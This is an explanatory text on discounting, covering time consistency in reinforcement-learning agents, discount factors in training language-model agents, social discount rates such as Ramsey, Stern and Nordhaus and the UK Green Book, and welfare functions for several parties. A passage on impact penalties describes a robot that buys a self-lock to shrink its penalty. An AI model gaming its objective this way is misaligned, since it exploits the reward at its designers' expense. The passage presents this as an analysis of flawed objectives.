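A constant discount factor γ keeps the relative weights of future rewards the same over time, because each passing step raises all the remaining weights by the same factor. A fixed end date also keeps them the same, even if the agent counts every reward before that date equally and ignores everything after it. A horizon that moves forward with the agent changes the relative weights, because rewards the agent used to ignore begin to count.

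Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent with a moving horizon gets no reward. The agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. If the agent counts only the current step and the next one, it always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and no cut-off, it collects at the third step. With a fixed end date at step 10, it waits until step 10 and gets 10/11.

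Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter say this rarely seems to cause serious trouble, presumably because few games reward endless delay. They also prove that small changes in the weights cause only small losses, so rounding errors in a computer's γ do little harm.

An agent that knows its weights on future rewards will change can plan for the change, as Laibson's savers do. In another example, the agent can take a reward of 4 now or move on and choose between two sequences of rewards. It now weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, but at the second step it will weight rewards at the remaining two steps by 3 and 1.

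| Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The agent would like the rewards 1, 1, 3, but it can foresee that it would switch to 1, 3, 0 at the second step, so it should take the reward of 4.

### The money pump

An agent that doesn't foresee its own reversals can lose money to anyone who does. Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically with k at 0.1 per day, like the woman who planned to wait for 100 but took 50 when the time came. It holds a promise of 50 in 30 days and pays a trader a small fee to swap it for 100 in 45 days. After 30 days, it pays a second fee to swap back. It now has the 50 it would have had anyway, minus two fees. This is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that is certain to leave it worse off. An agent that expected to swap back would refuse the first trade.

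A constant γ doesn't always prevent this kind of waste. Some safety researchers have proposed impact penalties, which reduce an AI system's reward when it changes how well it could achieve other goals. For example, a robot might be rewarded for reaching a blue button but penalized for changing how easily it could reach a red button, which isn't part of its task. If reaching the red button would be worth p, then being n squares from it is worth pγⁿ, and the penalty equals any change in that value.

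The shortest route to the blue button takes eight steps. It starts seven squares from the red button, passes within three squares of it and ends seven squares away. With γ at 0.8, the penalties along this route total 2p(γ³ − γ⁷), or about 0.60p. But if the robot can first lock itself out of moving south for 40 turns, it would need 43 turns to reach the red button. It would then incur a single penalty of about 0.21p and could walk the same route with no further penalty.

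The robot would therefore give up nearly 0.4p of reward for the lock. Anyone selling the lock could collect that amount, even though the robot takes the same route with or without it and would not have pressed the red button anyway. The problem is the penalty, which depends on what the robot could do as well as on what it does. If the designer includes the lock in the state description, the reward becomes Markovian and the robot's plans become consistent, but the robot still buys the lock because the objective rewards it for doing so.

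### When the risk is unknown

A known, constant risk of losing a reward has the same effect as a constant discount factor γ. If an agent has a risk λ of being destroyed per unit of time, its chance of surviving to collect a reward at time t is e^(−λt), which equals γ^t with γ = e^(−λ).

Usually the agent doesn't know the risk. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, build on a 1998 result by Sozou for this case. Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low risks are more likely than high ones. Its expected chance of surviving to time t is the average of e^(−λt) over those beliefs:

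$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1/k}{1/k+t} = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

On the hyperbolic curve, with k at 0.05 per step, a reward 200 steps away has a weight of about 9 per cent. If the agent were certain that the risk was 0.05, the weight would be only 0.005 per cent. The difference comes from the possibility that the risk is much lower than average, which would make the agent much more likely to survive that long.

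An agent that reasons like this can still be time-consistent. Surviving is evidence that the risk is low, so after s steps the agent's estimate of the mean risk should fall from k to k/(1 + ks). Its weight for a reward at time t is then (1 + ks)/(1 + kt), which is its original weight multiplied by the same number for every t, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires. In the money pump, 30 days without a broken promise would lower k from 0.1 to 0.025. The agent would then value 100 in 15 days at about 73 and would not swap back. Unknown risk can therefore explain the hyperbolic curve, but it justifies a reversal only if the agent has a reason to forget what it has learned.

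Fedus and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation where an agent picks one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. The simulation draws a new risk for each attempt, with k at 0.05. By the formula, paths 4 and 5 are both worth 2.22 on average. An agent that treated the average risk as certain would pick path 3, which is worth 2.07. Hyperbolic discounting estimated the paths' values far more accurately than any single γ. When the risks followed a different distribution with the same mean, its advantage over the best single γ was small.

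The hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard program on 14 of 19 Atari video games. But an agent that learned values for many discount factors and acted on only one of them did about as well. Learning about several horizons at once seems to have produced the gain, so the Atari results don't show that choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting is better.

### Tasks that never end

Some tasks, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre, have no natural end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue against discounting in these tasks. Under the usual definition, the best policy is the one with the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate choice for each state. Real problems have too many states for that, so agents use neural networks or other approximations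 that can't represent every policy. One available policy may then be better from some states and another from others, and the definition doesn't rank them.

To rank them, the designer has to decide how much each state counts. Counting only the starting state gives too much weight to the beginning of a life that may go on indefinitely. If each state instead counts in proportion to the time the agent spends there, the result is

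$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,v_\pi^\gamma(s) = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

where d_π(s) is the share of time that policy π spends in state s, v is the discounted value of that state, and r̄ is the average reward per step. Changing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies every policy's score by ten and leaves the ranking the same. Naik and colleagues conclude that the agent should maximise average reward directly.

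Common learning methods choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, which may not be the action that earns the most reward on average. In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 after five steps. It picks the 2 only if 2γ⁵ is greater than 1, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.87. But if both choices take equally long to return the agent to the same point, waiting for the 2 earns twice as much on average whatever γ is.

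A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some critical value up to 1. In this example the critical value is about 0.87. A γ above that value would solve the problem, but Naik and colleagues point out that the critical value depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which the designer doesn't know in advance. Choosing a γ very close to 1 to be safe makes most learning methods unstable.

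Their argument against treating an arbitrary γ as the goal is strong, but it doesn't rule out using γ as a setting, as Jiang and colleagues did to cope with an inaccurate model. They also accept that discounting could play a part in an algorithm that maximises average reward. The argument doesn't apply where the risk of destruction is real, because the task may then end at any time.

Average reward doesn't penalise an agent for wasting its first million steps if it acts perfectly afterwards, whereas Blackwell optimality does. The simple form of average reward also assumes that an agent's long-run average reward doesn't depend on where it started, which is false if an early mistake can be permanent.

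Discounting is easier to defend when every task ends. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, studied language models that get a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They proved that if the model can choose from a finite set of policies, a Blackwell-optimal one exists even when the set leaves out many possible policies. It gives the most correct answers and, among policies that tie on accuracy, reaches them in the fewest steps. For γ close to 1, a policy's score is approximately

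$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr]$$

where p is the chance of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct ones.

The discount factor, γ, sometimes has to be very close to 1. Suppose one policy is right 97 per cent of the time using 300 tokens (words or word-pieces), and another is right 95 per cent of the time using 100. With per-token discounting, the more accurate policy scores higher only if γ is above about 0.9999. At 0.999 it scores 0.72 and the other scores 0.86, so the model would learn to give the shorter, less accurate answers.

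### Where a language model's horizon ends

Developers mostly avoid this problem by not discounting. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor, γ, to 1. The total reward stays finite because every episode ends when the model produces an end-of-answer marker or reaches a maximum length. Even a mild discount per token would greatly reduce the reward for a long answer. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer after 5,000 tokens would earn less than 1 per cent of the reward for an immediate one.

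Not discounting also causes problems. *WEIR* (2026) shows that if the only reward comes at the end, every turn of an attempt gets the same learning target, so a turn that solved the problem gets no more credit than one that wasted time. The agent also has no reason to finish quickly. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Lower values of γ made the model use fewer turns, until it approached the efficient strategy of halving the remaining range each time. Other developers get a similar effect by limiting the number of turns.

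On harder tasks, the pressure to finish quickly can make agents skip necessary steps. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained agents on tasks that involve several apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm and turning off the others. After every turn, their method checked which parts of the task were complete and rewarded the agent for any progress. These are the shares of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs:

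| Model size (parameters) | γ = 0.95 per turn | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

The gain for the smallest model is hard to distinguish from the variation between training runs, but the gains for the other two are large. Ma and colleagues call discounting a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, the first turn of a successful attempt gets credit for 63 per cent of the final reward if the attempt takes 10 turns, but only 38 per cent if it takes 20. The agents learned to make shorter attempts and lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks.

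This fits the theory of Ayoub and colleagues, in which discounting shortens attempts without reducing success only if the discount factor γ is above a critical value. When they discounted only the reasoning tokens in experiments on mathematics problems, the models gave shorter answers without losing accuracy. For tasks that take dozens of turns, a γ of 0.95 per turn is probably too low.

A low γ can work well when each turn produces something useful. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that writes programs for graphics chips and revises them over several turns. Each turn gets credit for its own version's score plus the scores of later versions, discounted by γ. Of the settings tested, adding up the scores with γ at 0.4 gave the best improvement over eight turns. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) also discounts from turn to turn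 and reports that the right choice of γ is crucial.

When γ is 1, the agent's horizon is the end of the episode. Everything the reward measures up to that point counts fully, and nothing that happens afterwards counts. Developers can move this cut-off without changing γ. One method in the survey by Yang and colleagues gives no reward for answers over a length limit, and lowers the limit during training. A fixed cut-off keeps plans consistent within an episode, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition shows, but it can't give the agent a reason to consider later results. A coding agent rewarded when a program passes its tests gains nothing from making the program easy to maintain next year. Developers who want maintainability to count have to lengthen the episode or include an estimate of the later results in the final reward, as training with simulated outcomes does.

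## How much should effects on later generations count?

A coding agent's episode may end within hours, but a dam or a coal-fired power station affects people for a century or more, and most of them aren't born yet. Someone who pays for a flood barrier to protect a town in 2126 won't live to benefit from it. The people it will protect can't vote or bargain yet, so whoever decides today has to choose how much their interests count.

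Governments usually do this with a social discount rate, which they apply to benefits and costs for society as a whole.

### The Ramsey rule

The usual starting point is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who worked out in 1928 how much a country should save:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here r is the discount rate for goods and services measured in money. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is how much less weight people's welfare gets with each year of delay, simply because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. A person who is twice as rich gains half as much from an extra pound if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

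A pound that arrives in t years counts for less than a pound today for two reasons. Pure time preference multiplies its weight by e^(−δt). People will also be e^(gt) times as rich by then, so an extra pound will benefit them less, which multiplies its weight by e^(−ηgt). The combined weight is e^(−(δ+ηg)t), so the yearly discount rate is δ + ηg.

The discount rate can be well above zero even when everyone's welfare counts equally. With δ at 0, η at 1 and growth of 2 per cent, people will be twice as rich in 35 years, so an extra pound will count half as much then as it does now. If people become poorer, g is negative, and a later pound can count for more than a present one.

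### Stern and Nordhaus

Small differences in r have large effects over a century. In 2006, the economist Nicholas Stern led a review of climate change for the British government that called for deep cuts in emissions straight away. William Nordhaus, an American economist who had built one of the first models of the climate and the economy together, favoured cuts that started small and grew. Much of their disagreement came from the discount rate:

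| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of a loss of 1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 249,000 |
| Nordhaus (2007 model) | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 4,700 |

At Stern's rate, it is worth paying more than 50 times as much to prevent the same loss.

Only the growth rate is plainly empirical, and it accounts for the smaller part of the gap. If Stern had adopted only Nordhaus's growth rate, his discount rate would have been 2.1 per cent and the loss would be worth 125,000 today. If he had adopted only Nordhaus's δ and η, his discount rate would have been 4.1 per cent and the loss would be worth 18,000.

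Stern treated δ as an ethical choice. Nordhaus set δ and η so that his model's rate matched the returns people earn on investments, which makes them partly empirical. He reasoned that if other investments return 5.5 per cent, a government that spends money on a climate project returning 1.4 per cent leaves its descendants poorer than if it had chosen those investments instead.

That argument works only if somebody makes the better investment, leaves it alone for a century and then pays the proceeds to the people harmed by climate change. Otherwise it has the same weakness as Kaldor's test, because the winners may never compensate the losers. Market returns also reflect only the choices of people alive now, who are mostly planning for their own lifetimes.

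### Should welfare count for less because it comes later?

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The wound hurts as much as it would have hurt a child last week. With δ at 1.5 per cent, however, one person's welfare today counts as much as that of about four equally well-off people a century from now, or 1,700 people five centuries from now.

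Parfit thought that people who discount for time are really concerned about things that often go with it, such as later effects being less certain or later people being richer. He argued that planners should allow for each of these directly, since a distant effect can be certain and later people can be poor. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, took a similar view in a 2026 submission to the British government, which recommended setting δ to zero.

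One reason for a δ above zero is that there may be no later people. Stern chose 0.1 per cent to allow for this, which implies a nearly 10 per cent chance that humanity won't survive the next century. Discounting for this reason is the same as discounting for a known risk of losing a reward, so it doesn't treat anyone's welfare as less important. Applying the same rate to a policy meant to prevent extinction would be a mistake, because such a policy alters the risk.

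Another reason is that people have special obligations to those close to them. Parents may put their own children first, and perhaps a generation may favour its children over strangers in the distant future. Parfit accepted some of this, but he denied that it could justify a weight that keeps shrinking towards zero, or that it made serious harm to strangers more acceptable. For example, a mother may buy a bicycle for her own daughter rather than a stranger's, but her obligations to her daughter don't make it acceptable to leave broken glass where only strangers will tread on it.

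The third reason is that a δ near zero can require people to save far too much. In a simple economy where all growth comes from saving, and savings return r a year, saving a share s of income makes the economy grow at sr. The Ramsey rule then gives

$$s = \frac{r-\delta}{\eta r}$$

The economist Partha Dasgupta used this kind of calculation to criticise Stern's figures. With a return of 4 per cent, the results are:

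| δ | η | Share of income saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 97.5% |
| 1.5% | 1 | 62.5% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 49% |
| 1.5% | 2 | 31% |

No government could ask its citizens to live on 2.5 per cent of their income. In a real economy, new technology would also make later people richer even if nobody saved, so the required saving rate would be lower. In the table, raising η from 1 to 2 reduces saving more than raising δ to 1.5 per cent does. Raising η is also the better remedy, because it reduces the present generation's sacrifice on the grounds that later people will be richer, rather than because they are born later. Parfit's own answer was that morality limits how much anyone has to sacrifice, which is a reason to cap the sacrifice, not to discount the future.

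A higher η also affects how we should weigh gains to people alive today. If an extra pound matters less to a richer descendant, it should also matter less to a richer neighbour. At η = 2, a pound counts four times as much for someone with half the income, so anyone who uses that value to argue for saving less should also support considerable redistribution.

### Generations without end

If the future is infinite and δ is zero, a planner faces a different problem. Suppose generations alternate forever between welfare of 1 and welfare of 0, and a policy would raise one generation from 0 to 1. By the Pareto principle this is an improvement, since it helps somebody and hurts nobody. But the sequences with and without the policy both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so rearranging one gives the other. A planner who doesn't care about the order of generations therefore has to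 call them equally good.

A milder form of equal treatment requires only that swapping the welfare of two generations makes no difference. Discounting fails even this test, because it ranks 10 now and 5 later above 5 now and 10 later. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no continuous ranking of endless sequences can satisfy both this requirement and the Pareto principle. Continuity roughly means that tiny changes in welfare never cause a jump in the ranking. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that, even without continuity, no formula that gives every endless sequence a numerical score can satisfy both.

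Planners can still compare the running totals of two sequences and prefer the one whose total eventually stays higher. This method treats generations equally, but it gives no ranking when the totals keep overtaking each other.

The conflict between treating everyone equally and respecting the Pareto principle also disappears if the future is finite, because a plain sum of welfare then does both. A constant extinction risk has a similar effect. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and each year's welfare is weighted by the probability that humanity survives until then, the expected total is finite, at about 1,000 years' worth of welfare, even though every person who exists counts the same.

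Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a compromise in 1996. She objected that with ordinary discounting, what happens after some distant date can't change which of two policies ranks higher. She also rejected the opposite extreme, in which only the long run matters. A simple version of her criterion combines the two:

$$V = \theta(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t u(t) + (1-\theta)\lim_{t\to\infty} u(t)$$

Here u(t) is welfare in year t, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, divides the weight between a discounted average of welfare and the level welfare settles at in the long run. Suppose one policy gives welfare of 12 for 50 years and 8 ever after, while another gives 10 for ever. With γ at 0.97, the discounted averages are 11.1 and 10, so ordinary discounting favours the first policy. With θ at one half, the first policy scores 9.6 and the second scores 10, so the second ranks higher.

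The criterion doesn't treat generations equally, and it may not identify a best plan. If a country cuts down its forests and promises to regrow them later, each year of delay raises the discounted average and leaves the long-run level unchanged, as long as the forests eventually regrow. No year is therefore the best one to start regrowing them. Lattimore and Hutter's agent had a similar problem, because it always planned to collect its reward at the next step.

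### Why an uncertain rate falls with time

Even planners who agree on the ethics don't know how the economy will grow over the next century. Martin Weitzman, an American economist, showed in 1998 that this uncertainty is a reason to use a lower rate for more distant effects. Suppose the right rate is either 1 per cent or 7 per cent, with equal chances. The planner should average the weights that the rates produce instead of averaging the rates:

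| Delay | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 3.9% |
| 100 years | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |

If the discount rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per cent, the average present value of a loss a century away depends almost entirely on the 1 per cent case, because discounting at 7 per cent leaves almost nothing. A loss of 1 million then counts as 185,000 today, compared with 20,000 at a constant 4 per cent. An agent that doesn't know its risk of destruction discounts hyperbolically for the same reason, and the same arithmetic applies to a group whose members differ in patience.

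The result depends on the uncertainty persisting. If the rate were drawn afresh each year from 1 and 7 per cent, the equivalent rate would stay at 3.9 per cent. Christian Gollier, a French economist, pointed out that averaging the future value of an investment made today gives the opposite answer. One pound invested for a century grows to either £2.70 or £868. The average is about £435, equivalent to a rate of 6.3 per cent. In 2010 he and Weitzman showed that both methods give the same rate once the planner allows for how much people will need the money in each case. That rate falls over time towards the lowest possible value.

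A government that adopts falling discount rates may later want to change its plans. Suppose it discounts at 3 per cent a year for the first 30 years and 2.5 per cent after that. Today it prefers a benefit of 102.7 in year 32 to one of 100 in year 31, because it discounts the extra year at only 2.5 per cent. When year 31 arrives, it will apply the same schedule from that date, discount the extra year at 3 per cent, and take the 100. This is time inconsistency unless the government has learned something in the meantime about what the rate should be.

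### Expert opinion and official rates

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 experts on discounting. The median recommended annual discount rate for risk-free benefits was 2 per cent, which more than three-quarters of the experts found acceptable. An earlier version of the paper reported recommendations from 0 to 10 per cent. A benefit of 1 million in a century is worth 1 million today at 0 per cent, but only about 73 at 10 per cent.

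Most of the experts didn't use the simple Ramsey rule to choose their rates. They therefore agree on a tolerable rate but not on the reasons for it, so their agreement can't settle the ethical question about δ.

Two of the survey's authors later reviewed the British government's rate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, broke down the old rate and their proposed one as follows:

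| | Old rate | Proposed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Falling value of extra money (η) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Allowance for catastrophe | 1% | – |
| Allowance for rare economic disasters | – | −0.5% |
| Result | 3.5% | 1.875%, adjusted to 2% |
| Allowance for the risk of ordinary projects | – | 1% |
| Final rate | 3.5% | 3% |

The chance of an economic disaster lowers the discount rate because savings would be more valuable to a much poorer society. The allowance for ordinary projects raises it, since many of them pay off best when the economy is doing well. Freeman and Groom proposed only 1.5 per cent for projects such as pandemic preparation, which help most when things go badly. They raised the 1.875 per cent rate to 2 per cent after comparing it with other evidence, including government bond yields and a new survey.

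The Treasury announced the cut in the discount rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent in September 2026, saying it wanted to give transport, housing and similar projects a "fairer hearing", Parashuraman reported for Reuters. On 28 October 2026, the Treasury updated *The Green Book* (2013), which sets out the government's rules for judging spending proposals, to change the book's approach to discounting. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

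Britain's previous discount rates already fell over time. HM Treasury described them as 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years, 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 per cent after that, with nothing counted beyond 125 years. Freeman and Groom recommended 3, then 2.5, then 2.25 per cent from year 76. Under their schedule, £1 million in a century would be worth about £78,000 today, up from £51,000 under the old one.

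The United States has moved in the other direction. Its Office of Management and Budget issues Circular A-4, the guidance that federal agencies use to assess regulations. The 2003 version set discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. The 7 per cent rate reflects the return on private capital, on the reasoning that regulations can displace private investment. A 2023 revision dropped it and set a rate of 2 per cent. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell says this rate would fall gradually to 1.1 per cent for effects in the 2160s and early 2170s.

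The revision didn't last long. As *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts, agencies began applying it to proposed rules in March 2024, and OMB later rescinded it. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that President Trump's Executive Order 14192, issued in January 2025, reinstated the 2003 version. These are the values that each set of rules gives to a benefit of 1 million in 30 years:

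| Guidance | Rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 version (reinstated in 2025) | 7% | 131,000 |
| US, 2003 version (reinstated in 2025) | 3% | 412,000 |
| US, 2023 version | 2% | 552,000 |
| UK, until October 2026 | 3.5% | 356,000 |
| UK, from October 2026 | 3% | 412,000 |

The American government also uses a 7 per cent discount rate to track the cost of regulations under Executive Order 14192. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the OMB office that reviews regulations, counts an ongoing cost of $200 million as $187 million if it begins in 2025 and $163 million if it begins in 2027. OMB also publishes discount rates each year that agencies use for narrower questions, such as whether to lease or buy a building. The latest ones don't apply to regulations or to weighing the costs and benefits of public investment (OMB, 2026).

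### False precision and present harms

Some critics object to putting numbers on the far future at all. Müller and Spielkamp make this objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns for accountability in the use of automated systems. They criticise longtermism, which they define as the idea that far-future effects should dominate our decisions. If a planner multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future people, the result outweighs any present harm. But the probabilities are personal judgments about events without precedent, so the calculation looks far more rigorous than it is.

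The choice between helping people now and protecting later generations can depend on a probability too small for anyone to measure. Suppose that 10 trillion people could live in the future, and a programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Its expected benefit is 10 million lives, far more than a hospital programme that saves 20,000 people now. If the true reduction is one in ten billion, the expected benefit is only 1,000 lives, and the hospital should get the money.

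Müller and Spielkamp add that this kind of calculation favours risks that are easy to model. Human rights violations can weaken democracy, which makes countries worse at cooperating against a catastrophe. Müller and Spielkamp consider this route to collapse about as plausible as an AI system that pursues the wrong goals, but say that longtermists give it much less attention.

Official discount rates can also look more precise than they are. Freeman and Groom give plausible ranges for each part of their formula, and combining the extremes gives a risk-free rate anywhere from 0 to 3.1 per cent. At those rates, a loss of £1 million in a century would be worth between £46,000 and £1 million today. They still recommend that officials use a single rate and stop testing alternatives, because they think a present value should reflect the Treasury's best single view. For projects that affect several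 generations, they would also have officials report undiscounted benefits and costs over time, to keep questions of fairness visible. Those figures are useful, but a minister couldn't tell from them whether a slightly different rate would have reversed the recommendation.

Defenders of explicit weights can reply that a decision implies a weight whether or not anyone writes it down. If a town refuses to spend £50 million on a barrier that would certainly prevent £1 billion of flood damage in 100 years, and has no other reason to refuse, it is discounting at more than 3 per cent a year. Leaving out the number hides that judgment from people who might dispute it. This reply works well for flood barriers, where engineers can estimate the damage, but is less convincing for extinction risks, where the planner lacks a probability that no discount rate can supply.

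Müller and Spielkamp themselves accept that future people matter, and a planner can give those people weight without letting their interests override everyone else's. She could rule out any policy that violates people's basic rights, whatever its total benefit, and use weights only to choose among the rest. Rights give less guidance on how to divide a budget between a hospital ward and a stockpile of vaccines for the next pandemic, since paying for either one violates nobody's rights.

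## How can a planner represent several parties at once?

Before deciding how to weigh the parties against each other, a planner choosing between a hospital ward and a vaccine stockpile can write down how each option would affect each party. In a Markov decision process, this means replacing the single reward with a reward vector, a list with one number for each party. A policy then has a separate return for each party.

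Suppose a district has one mobile water pump for the dry season and two villages, A and B. It can put the pump in either village or halfway between them. Everyone would have to carry water home from the halfway point, so each village would benefit much less:

| Policy | Return to A | Return to B |
|---|---|---|
| Pump in A | 10 | 0 |
| Pump in B | 0 | 10 |
| Pump halfway | 4 | 4 |

*Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) says that one policy dominates another if it is at least as good for every party and better for at least one. The Pareto front is the set of returns from policies that no other policy dominates. All three policies in the table are on the front, but a badly placed pump that gave the villages 3 and 4 would not be, because the halfway pump dominates it.

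The planner can fix the parties' weights before looking for a policy, or work out the Pareto front and let people choose from it. Fixing the weights takes less work, because the planner needs to find only one policy. But few people can say in advance whether party A should count for 0.5 or 0.6, and choosing may be easier once they see the results. Their preferences may also change. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should move fast when it has plenty of energy and carefully when it is running low.

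A Pareto front is less helpful when there are many parties, because it rules out very few policies. If two policies affect each party in unrelated ways, the chance that one is better for everyone is 1 in 2 with two parties, but only about 1 in 500 with ten. Someone still has to choose among the remaining policies, and the front doesn't determine who that should be.

### What a weighted sum can't pick

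Let *w* be the weight on village A and 1 − *w* the weight on B. The pump scores 10*w* in A, 10(1 − *w*) in B and 4 halfway. Whatever *w* is, either 10*w* or 10(1 − *w*) is at least 5, so no weighted sum picks the halfway pump. If the halfway pump gave each village 6 instead of 4, it would have the highest score for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6. On a graph of the two returns, a weighted sum can pick only points on or beyond the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and (4, 4) lies below that line.

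Two other social welfare functions do rank the halfway pump highest. The Nash product, named after John Nash, multiplies the parties' returns, which gives 16 for the halfway pump and 0 for the others. The worst-off rule, often associated with John Rawls, uses only the lowest return, which is 4 for the halfway pump and 0 for the others.

Unlike a weighted sum, the Nash product gives the same ranking whatever units each party's returns are measured in. Multiplying all of A's returns by ten just multiplies every product by ten. But the ranking does depend on where zero is. If each village already had a well worth 10, and the planner counted it, the returns would be (20, 10), (10, 20) and (14, 14). The products would be 200, 200 and 196, and the halfway pump would come last. The planner therefore has to decide what counts as getting nothing. The worst-off rule would still pick the halfway pump,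 but it would also reject any gain to A, however large, that left B slightly worse off when B already had less.

### Before or after the coin lands

The district could also toss a coin to decide which village gets the pump. Each village would then get 5 on average, more than the 4 it would get from the halfway pump. But one village would end up with nothing however the coin landed.

Whether the toss is better depends on when the planner applies the welfare function W. She can average each village's return and then apply W, which gives the welfare of expected returns. Or she can apply W to each possible result and then average, which gives the expected welfare of returns:

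$$W\big(\mathbb{E}[G_A],\, \mathbb{E}[G_B]\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[W(G_A, G_B)\big]$$

Here G_A and G_B are the villages' returns, and 𝔼 means the average over everything that could happen. With the Nash product as W, the two methods give:

| | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pump halfway | 16 | 16 |
| Coin toss | 25 | 0 |

The two methods also give different values for the toss under the worst-off rule, 5 and 0. A weighted sum gives the same value with either method, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

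Researchers use both methods. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) applies welfare functions to expected returns, while *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) scores each possible history for fairness and then averages the scores. A developer's claim that a system "maximises Nash welfare" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether welfare is calculated from expected returns or calculated for each history and then averaged.

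The choice also depends on what the returns measure. If they are litres of water, villagers may well prefer 4 for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing, since the first few litres keep them alive. The toss would then be a bad gamble for both villages, even without any concern for equality. If the returns are utilities that already reflect how each village feels about risk, both villages prefer the toss, and a planner who chooses the halfway pump overrules them.

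### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 explains why a planner can't avoid this conflict without using a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate set out its premises:

- Each party has a utility function and ranks gambles by their expected utility.
- The group also has a utility function and ranks gambles in the same way.
- If two gambles give every party the same expected utility, they also give the group the same expected utility.

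It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant. To see why, suppose another option would give each village 5 for certain. The coin toss also gives each village 5 on average, so the group must value the two equally. The group's value for the toss is the average of its values for a pump in A, (10, 0), and a pump in B, (0, 10), so its value for (5, 5) must be halfway between those two. Applying the same argument to other gambles rules out every curved welfare function. The Nash product, for example, gives (10, 0) and (0, 10) a score of 0 but gives (5, 5) a score of 25.

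These premises even allow negative weights. To exclude those, the planner has to add that the group's ranking of gambles follows the Pareto principle.

A planner who uses the Nash product has to give up one of the premises, and the method of averaging determines which. If she uses the expected welfare of returns, she picks the halfway pump although both villages expect more from the toss, which violates the Pareto principle. If she uses the welfare of expected returns, she respects the villages' preferences, but the group no longer ranks gambles by expected utility, because she rates the toss at 25 and both of its possible results at 0.

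That can also make her time-inconsistent. Once A wins the toss, she rates that result at 0 and another toss at 25, so she wants to toss again. The same thing happens after every toss, so the pump is never delivered.

### Is a coin toss fairer?

In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to the premise that a group should rank gambles by expected utility. With equal weights of 1, a weighted sum gives 10 both for tossing a coin to decide who gets the pump and for giving it to A. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gave B a fair chance. If he was right, the value of a gamble to a group depends on more than the value of its possible results.

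Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that the description of the results is incomplete because it treats losing a fair toss the same as losing to an official's favouritism. If being passed over without a chance makes B worse off by 1, giving the pump to A totals 9 and the toss totals 10, so the toss has the higher weighted sum. The fuller description also explains why the planner shouldn't toss again, since B has already had its chance.

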